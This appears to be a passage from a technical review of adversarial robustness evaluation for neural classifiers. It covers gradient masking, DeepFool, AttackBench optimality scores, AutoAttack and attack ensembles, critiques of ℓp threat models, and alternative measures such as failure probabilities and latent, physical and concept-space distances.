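Gradient masking, which can inflate the CLEVER score, can also make an attack miss a nearby label change. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that some defences mask gradients deliberately and others by accident, and that the apparent security often disappears under attacks that don't use the defended network's gradients.

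DeepFool is especially vulnerable to gradient masking because it uses the gradient to choose both the direction and the length of each step. A line search back towards the original image can correct for steps that are too long, but not for steps in the wrong direction.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, masked gradients by making the scores larger. It trained a network with all scores divided by a constant such as 100 and removed the division afterwards, so the scores in use were about 100 times larger. A lead of 5 becomes 500, and the gradient of the softmax probabilities is then of the order of $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and DeepFool fails if it runs on the probabilities. The scaling makes no difference if DeepFool runs on the scores, because the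 lead and its gradient both grow by a factor of 100 and their ratio stays the same.

Milder rounding can also weaken an attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies numerical error in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, as a cause of overestimated robustness. For the correct class, that gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the class. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once the class's logit exceeds the others by more than about 17.

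Another defence, k-winners-take-all, replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, making the output jump. The gradient is therefore accurate only within a very small region, and a long step based on it has an almost unpredictable effect on the output.

Researchers check for gradient masking by comparing attacks with an expected order of strength. An attack with full access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without it. According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), the main warning sign is that transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for a different network, outperform attacks that use the network's own gradients. In the paper's tests of an object detector, transferred examples had almost no effect while gradient attacks had a strong effect, which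 counts against masking.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) instead compares PGD with SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs at randomly shifted inputs:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{J(x + \alpha v_i) - J(x - \alpha v_i)}{2\alpha}\, v_i,$$

where every entry of each direction $v_i$ is randomly 1 or −1. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except one kernel classifier, and the paper concludes that only this one masks its gradients. The positive result is convincing, but the negative ones are less so. With $N = 16$ and 784 pixels, the estimate has an expected cosine of about $\sqrt{16/800}$, or 0.14, with the true gradient, so each step points about 82° away from it. Repeated steps average out some of this noise, but an attack this imprecise could easily lose to PGD even on a network with moderate masking.

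Gradient masking can also arise in ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, a popular variant, adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. *Auto-ART* reports that Li and colleagues traced some of TRADES's apparent robustness to masking that appears only with certain training settings. *Auto-ART* also lists gradient masking as a problem that is still evolving, with no single test that works for every kind of model.

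### AttackBench and the optimality score

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the settings for comparing it with earlier ones. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under common settings. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each run could make up to 2,000 queries per image. When an attack reached the limit, AttackBench returned zero gradients, which stopped further progress without crashing the program. It also recorded the best adversarial example found at any point, since some implementations return the last one instead. For fixed-budget attacks, it searched for the smallest ε that works.

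The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best distance that any of the attacks found for each image. Write $d_a(x)$ for attack $a$'s distance, $d^*(x)$ for the smallest distance over all attacks and $\varepsilon_0$ for the largest $d^*$ in the test set. Cinà and colleagues define optimality through areas under robustness curves, and for one model their definition reduces to

$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - \min(d_a(x), \varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\varepsilon_0 - d^*(x)\big)},$$

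with both sums over the correctly classified images. An attack that always finds the best known distance scores 1, and an attack that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

One very robust image can greatly change an attack's optimality, which is not a ratio of distances. Suppose the best distances for five images are 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14, and an attack returns distances that are 50% too long. Its optimality is 5.5/20, or 28%. If the last distance were 60 instead of 14, the same 50% error would give 186/204, or 91%. Optimality is therefore a sensible way to rank attacks on the same model, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that the distances are 10% too long.

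DeepFool was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 in both norms tested, with an average optimality of 41% in ℓ2 and 47% in ℓ∞, compared with 93% and 98% for the best attacks. The table breaks down the ℓ2 scores for DeepFool and three other attacks, using one implementation of each.

| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool | FAB | DDN | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
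| Certified defence | 58% | 86% | 89% | 71% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| k-winners-take-all | 1% | 1% | 83% | 96% |

The last row shows the effect of masking. DeepFool and FAB both step to a linearised boundary, and their distances on this network were almost useless, while DDN and APGD control their step length separately and still did well. DeepFool changed the label of every image, so its success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

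In ℓ∞, even the fast gradient sign method scored higher than DeepFool, 63% against 47%. Leaving out the k-winners-take-all network narrows the gap to 66% against 58%. This reverses the ranking in the DeepFool paper, where the sign method had to use a single ε for all images. However, DeepFool stops early, and in ℓ∞ it used only about 260 of its 2,000 queries on average.

In some cases, the software affected the result as much as the algorithm did. APGD scored 91% in ℓ1 with its inventors' code but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox starts the attack from five random points by default, which used up the allowed queries before the attack tried smaller thresholds. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the inventors' version scored 36% and another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 96%. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool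 could crash on a batch of images because of an out-of-range index, and versions of two other attacks also crashed.

One of the published scores is anomalous. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass, computed no gradient and succeeded on 5.2% of the images, which must be the ones the network already misclassified. Its score should be zero by definition, but the published figure is 66%, about the same as DeepFool's. Scores for attacks that often fail are therefore doubtful. DeepFool's scores are probably sound, because the tested version changed the label of nearly every image.

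### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% on average, so different attacks must be best on different images. An evaluator can exploit this by running several and keeping the smallest distance for each image:

$$\hat\rho(x) = \min_a d_a(x) \ge \rho(f, x).$$

If one attack finds distances of 5, 9 and 12 for three images and another finds 8, 6 and 12, taking the smaller distance for each image gives 5, 6 and 12. The mean of these combined distances is 7.7, compared with 8.7 for each attack alone. Adding an attack takes more computing time but can't make the combined estimate worse.

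AutoAttack applies the same idea at a fixed ε, counting an image as robust only if four attacks all fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, without a target label;
- APGD aimed at particular labels, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio;
- FAB, also aimed at particular labels;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and keeps random square-shaped changes that help.

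The mixture of attacks guards against several kinds of failure. The difference of logits ratio divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it stays the same when all scores are multiplied by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did. Square Attack can succeed where the gradients are useless. The fixed settings stop experimenters from weakening the attack by accident, though they can still do so on purpose to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as ineffective on its models, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. The resulting robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard, an error that is small for most purposes but large enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

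*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that PGD overestimates robustness because it maximizes a surrogate loss instead of directly searching for a wrong label. The paper's own attack avoids the surrogate loss. Without restarts, it matched the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, measured on CIFAR-10, so a combination isn't always necessary.

### Ensembles against AutoAttack

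AutoAttack uses a fixed set of four attacks, and its output doesn't show whether another attack would have found more adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks by the measured gain in optimality per query. They built three nested combinations, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on 13 robust models not used in the selection. The table compares the largest combination with AutoAttack on those models.

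| Norm | Models with equal or higher optimality than AutoAttack | Models with equal or lower robust accuracy at the standard ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the new combination of attacks in ℓ∞ at the standard threshold, the setting in which researchers use it most. In ℓ2 the combination is clearly stronger. On one ImageNet model at ε = 3, robust accuracy is 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. Both used the same 1,000 images, so AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples for at least 48 images on which the combination succeeded. With only 4,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models in ℓ2,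 but on only 8 in ℓ1.

The comparison of optimality is somewhat less direct than the one at the standard ε, because Scionis and colleagues had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten thresholds and measured optimality against the best distances from their own pool of attacks. They warn that this pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients, because it contains only gradient-based attacks. An evaluator who suspects masking should add Square Attack or another gradient-free method.

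On the 13 test models, the largest combination's average optimality was between 98.9% and 99.6% in these three norms. The rest of the pool could therefore add little, but the distances may still exceed ρ, because optimality can be 100% even if every attack misses the same nearby label change. An exact solver can reveal such a miss, as it did for PGD on MNIST. There are no exact distances for the 30 robust models, so their results, like DeepFool's in 2015, are upper bounds that a better attack may lower.

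## What the distance says about real vulnerability

Even an exact distance would not be enough to determine how vulnerable a classifier is in use. Inferring vulnerability from distance assumes that attackers keep their changes small and that small changes don't alter the meaning of an image. It also relies only on the nearest failure, ignoring how many others lie nearby.

### Attackers who need not keep the change small

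Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found more than fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The team looked for a real system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no convincing case. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate visible changes. Spammers compose an image from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to fool the classifier. The usual example in the literature is a faintly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misclassifies, but anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

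A limit on the norm also rules out changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a photograph by one pixel, which is usually a large change in every ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only background pixels, the digits stayed legible but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

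In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If it lowers ordinary accuracy by $a$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $b$ points, it reduces the overall error only when attacks make up more than $a/(a+b)$ of the inputs. With a loss of 10 points and a gain of 40, this threshold is 20%. For one defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, it is 7.1%.

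This objection weakens conclusions from a large ρ much more than conclusions from a small one. A small ρ still means that someone who can edit the pixels can fool the classifier, and removing the limit on the change makes that easier. A large ρ is evidence of robustness to only one kind of change, so the classifier may still be vulnerable to others.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that the ℓ2 threat may not be realistic for images. They defend it as a basic case that researchers can study mathematically and experimentally, and they hope the insights carry over to harder cases. They also use the smallest perturbation to probe the shape of the decision boundary. For example, they trained an 18-layer network with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. PGD at 8/255 reduced both versions to zero robust accuracy, so it couldn't distinguish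 them. The median distance SuperDeepFool found was 0.21 with pooling and 0.16 without, and the version with pooling also had smaller gradients and less curvature.

A fixed-budget attack can also detect this difference if ε is small enough. At ε = 2/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2% with pooling and 1.1% without. The size of the measured difference also depends on the attack. DeepFool's median distances were 0.90 with pooling and 0.40 without, which makes pooling look far more important than it does with SuperDeepFool.

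Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recall that Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small ℓp perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might help with other problems. By 2018, the best solutions trained directly on the ℓp measure and didn't seem to protect against other threats. This weakens the security justification for measuring the distance, but the distance is still useful for studying a network's geometry, which doesn't require an attacker.

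### Small changes that alter the true label

The threshold ε is supposed to leave the meaning of the image unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by looking for the reverse of an adversarial example. In their version, a small change gives the image a new true label, while the classifier keeps its old answer. They write the distance to the nearest such image as

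$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|r\| : O(x + r) \notin \{y, \bot\}\},$$

where $O$ is the label that people would give, $y$ is the original label and $\bot$ means "not a recognisable digit". If ρ(f, x) is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the classifier gives the old label to an image that people would label differently. Increasing ρ is therefore an improvement only up to a point.

To make such images automatically, the researchers started with an MNIST digit. They slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, then used the closest match as a guide for changing the original. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit.

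| Norm and size of the change | Method | Share of images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, typically 25 pixels | automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

They tried the images on a network proven to have 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. The network agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automatically generated images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, and the changes to these images altered the right label.

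At a threshold of 0.4, adversarial frequency would rank a classifier that always agreed with the human labellers as far less robust than the certified network, even though the certified network is the worse classifier. The first classifier's label would change within 0.4 for 88% of the images in the handmade sample, so its adversarial frequency would be at least 88%. The certified network's is at most 13%. The sample is small, but its standard error of about 5 percentage points is much smaller than this gap.

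Networks trained to be robust agreed with people less often on these images than an undefended network did. On the ℓ∞ images at 0.4 whose label had changed, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time and a PGD-trained network 16%. In a further test, training against larger perturbations lowered agreement, even at training thresholds below 0.1.

Risse and colleagues considered 0.3 a reasonable threshold for MNIST because the closest two images of different digits are 0.88 apart. The handmade images show that this argument is incomplete, because a dataset contains only a small part of the images that people can read, and a readable image of another digit may lie much closer than any in the dataset.

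On colour images the objection has less force at the usual thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and an example in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Both are well above the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. The best attacks on ImageNet networks need a median ℓ2 size of about 0.1 to 0.8, so a wide range of perturbations can fool a network but are too small for such a replacement.

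But random noise of size 19 was imperceptible in the same photograph, so any ℓ2 threshold that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. A better distance would have to place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

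### How common failures are nearby

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object that the smallest perturbation conveys little about how prevalent adversarial examples are. They propose measuring the probability of failure instead:

$$\mathcal{I} = \Pr_{X \sim p}\big[s(X) \ge 0\big] = \int \mathbb{I}[s(x') \ge 0]\, p(x')\, dx'.$$

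Here $p$ is a chosen distribution of inputs, for example uniform over all perturbations of $x$ up to size ε. The function $s$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the original label's score, so it is positive when the label has changed and zero when there is a tie.

Two inputs can have the same ρ and very different failure probabilities. Suppose that each has 784 values and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, and that ε is 0.2. The label changes at the first input when one particular value rises by 0.1 or more, and at the second when the average of all 784 values does. If each value changes by a random amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the classifier fails at the first input 25% of the time. The average change at the second has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the probability of failure there is below $10^{-100}$. An attacker who can compute gradients fools the classifier equally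 easily at both inputs.

If the scores are continuous, the failure probability becomes positive as soon as ε exceeds ρ, so in theory one could read ρ off it. In practice nobody can observe such rare events by plain sampling. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw random points and compute $s$ for each.
2. Keep a fixed share with the highest values, say a tenth.
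3. Copy these points to restore the original number, and move each copy at random without letting its $s$ fall below the lowest value kept.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares together.

If each round keeps a tenth of the samples, ten rounds can estimate a probability of $10^{-10}$ without drawing ten billion samples. The procedure would never end if no failure existed, so it stops once the estimate falls below a chosen floor. Reaching that floor is statistical evidence of robustness but does not prove it. The method reproduced the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and also ran on larger networks.

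Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define probabilistic robustness over pairs of inputs:

$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\|x' - x\| \;\Big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta\Big] \ge 1 - \eta.$$

For two inputs that are at most δ apart, the outputs should differ by no more than $k$ times the distance between the inputs, except with probability η. The condition concerns the scores or class probabilities, so two inputs can satisfy it and still get different labels if a decision boundary lies between them. The paper proposes enclosing all possible violations in a set of polyhedra and sampling inside them to estimate η, but it reports no experiments.

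The definition also depends heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. Two independent photographs are almost never within a few grey levels of each other, so the condition on δ applies to few pairs unless $\mathcal{D}$ is a model that generates close pairs.

Mangal and colleagues intend their measure for settings without an attacker, and failure probabilities in general seem best suited to such settings. Goodfellow, in a dissenting passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that the volume of errors rarely matters for security. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point per image, which has no volume, yet that point usually fools an undefended network. Wang and colleagues likewise treat robustness to deliberate attacks and to accidental corruption as separate properties. A network with a small ρ and a tiny failure probability is seriously vulnerable to an attacker, though sensor noise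 will rarely make it fail.

### Distances in a latent space

If pixel norms capture meaning poorly, one can measure the change in a generative model's latent space instead, as Buzhinsky and colleagues did with their versions of frequency and severity. Before searching for a perturbation, they shrink the list of numbers that encodes the image slightly towards zero, so that the perturbed version stays likely under the generative model. The table compares ordinary training with training on noisy images, for a task with face photographs (CelebA) and one with bedrooms and churches (LSUN). Both mean distances are ℓ2 lengths divided by the square root of the number of entries.

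| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Mean pixel distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| CelebA, noisy images | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| LSUN, ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| LSUN, noisy images | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

Training on noise made the pixel distance three to five times longer, but the latent distance stayed the same or became slightly shorter. These results come from small two-class networks. The latent distances are upper bounds found with PGD, and they depend on the generative model. With the setting used in the table, about half of the CelebA perturbations contained visible artefacts, so the classifier may have been reacting to flaws in the generative model.

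### Distances in units of measurement error

*MiniFool*, the physics attack that scales each change by its measurement uncertainty, minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\frac{x'_i - x_i}{s\,\sigma_i}\Big)^2 + f(x')^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty of value $i$, $f$ is the score of the original class, between 0 and 1, and $s$ scales all the uncertainties. Leaving the input alone costs at most 1, so the best solution never has a root-mean-square change of more than $s$ uncertainties. The smallest $s$ at which the label flips then serves as a distance.

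The physicists applied this to IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. A neural network had helped identify seven candidate tau neutrinos, with 0.5 false ones expected. At $s = 1$, which corresponds to a realistic uncertainty of 10% per pixel, one of the seven changed label. The other six required $s$ of about 10, an uncertainty that the experiment rules out. In simulations, electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos typically changed label at $s$ of about 1 or less, while genuine tau neutrinos did so only at much larger values.

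The comparison with simulations makes the one fragile candidate suspicious. A flip at $s = 1$ doesn't by itself make an error likely, because independent measurement errors would hardly ever combine in the direction of the attack. For particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider, the physicists lacked uncertainties for the more than 600 inputs and used a simple scale instead, so $s$ had no physical meaning.

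### Distances between concepts

A concept bottleneck model estimates attributes that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's beak, then classifies the image from those estimates alone. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) defines the distance as the smallest ℓ2 change to the attributes that changes the label. Its model used a linear classifier to predict one of 15 bird species from 312 attributes. The typical distance was 0.46 with ordinary training and higher when training penalized short distances.

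| Training | Accuracy | Reported concept distance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| Moderate penalty | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| Stronger penalty | 61.6% | 4,249 |

The paper's abstract pairs the distance of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of about 2 points, but these come from different rows. The largest distance is also impossible. Every attribute lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of attributes can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If changing the label required moving farther than that, the classifier would give every bird the same label and couldn't reach 61.6% accuracy.

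The algorithm probably causes the error. It searches for a point where all the other classes tie just behind the new label. This condition is much stricter than a change of label and can put the point extremely far away. Sridhar also argues that a longer concept distance makes attacks on the pixels harder. According to the proof, the pixel change must be at least the concept distance divided by the Lipschitz constant of the attribute network, but the paper doesn't report that constant.

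### Text and language models

Words are discrete, so text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. One can count edits instead, as ℓ0 counts changed pixels, but a single edit, such as deleting "not" from a review, can reverse the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. A classifier should change its answer for these edited documents, as it should for the handmade digits.

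Failure probabilities are easier to apply to text than distances are. Estimating them requires a way to draw random variations and a score for how close each one comes to failing, but not a norm or a gradient.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest using minimal perturbations to probe the embedding space of large language models, where the model represents words as lists of numbers. They report no experiment on this, and a point in that space may not correspond to any text a user could type. A vision-language model also accepts images, so one could measure a pixel distance for a fixed image and question. That requires a rule for when two answers count as different, because two free-text answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing.
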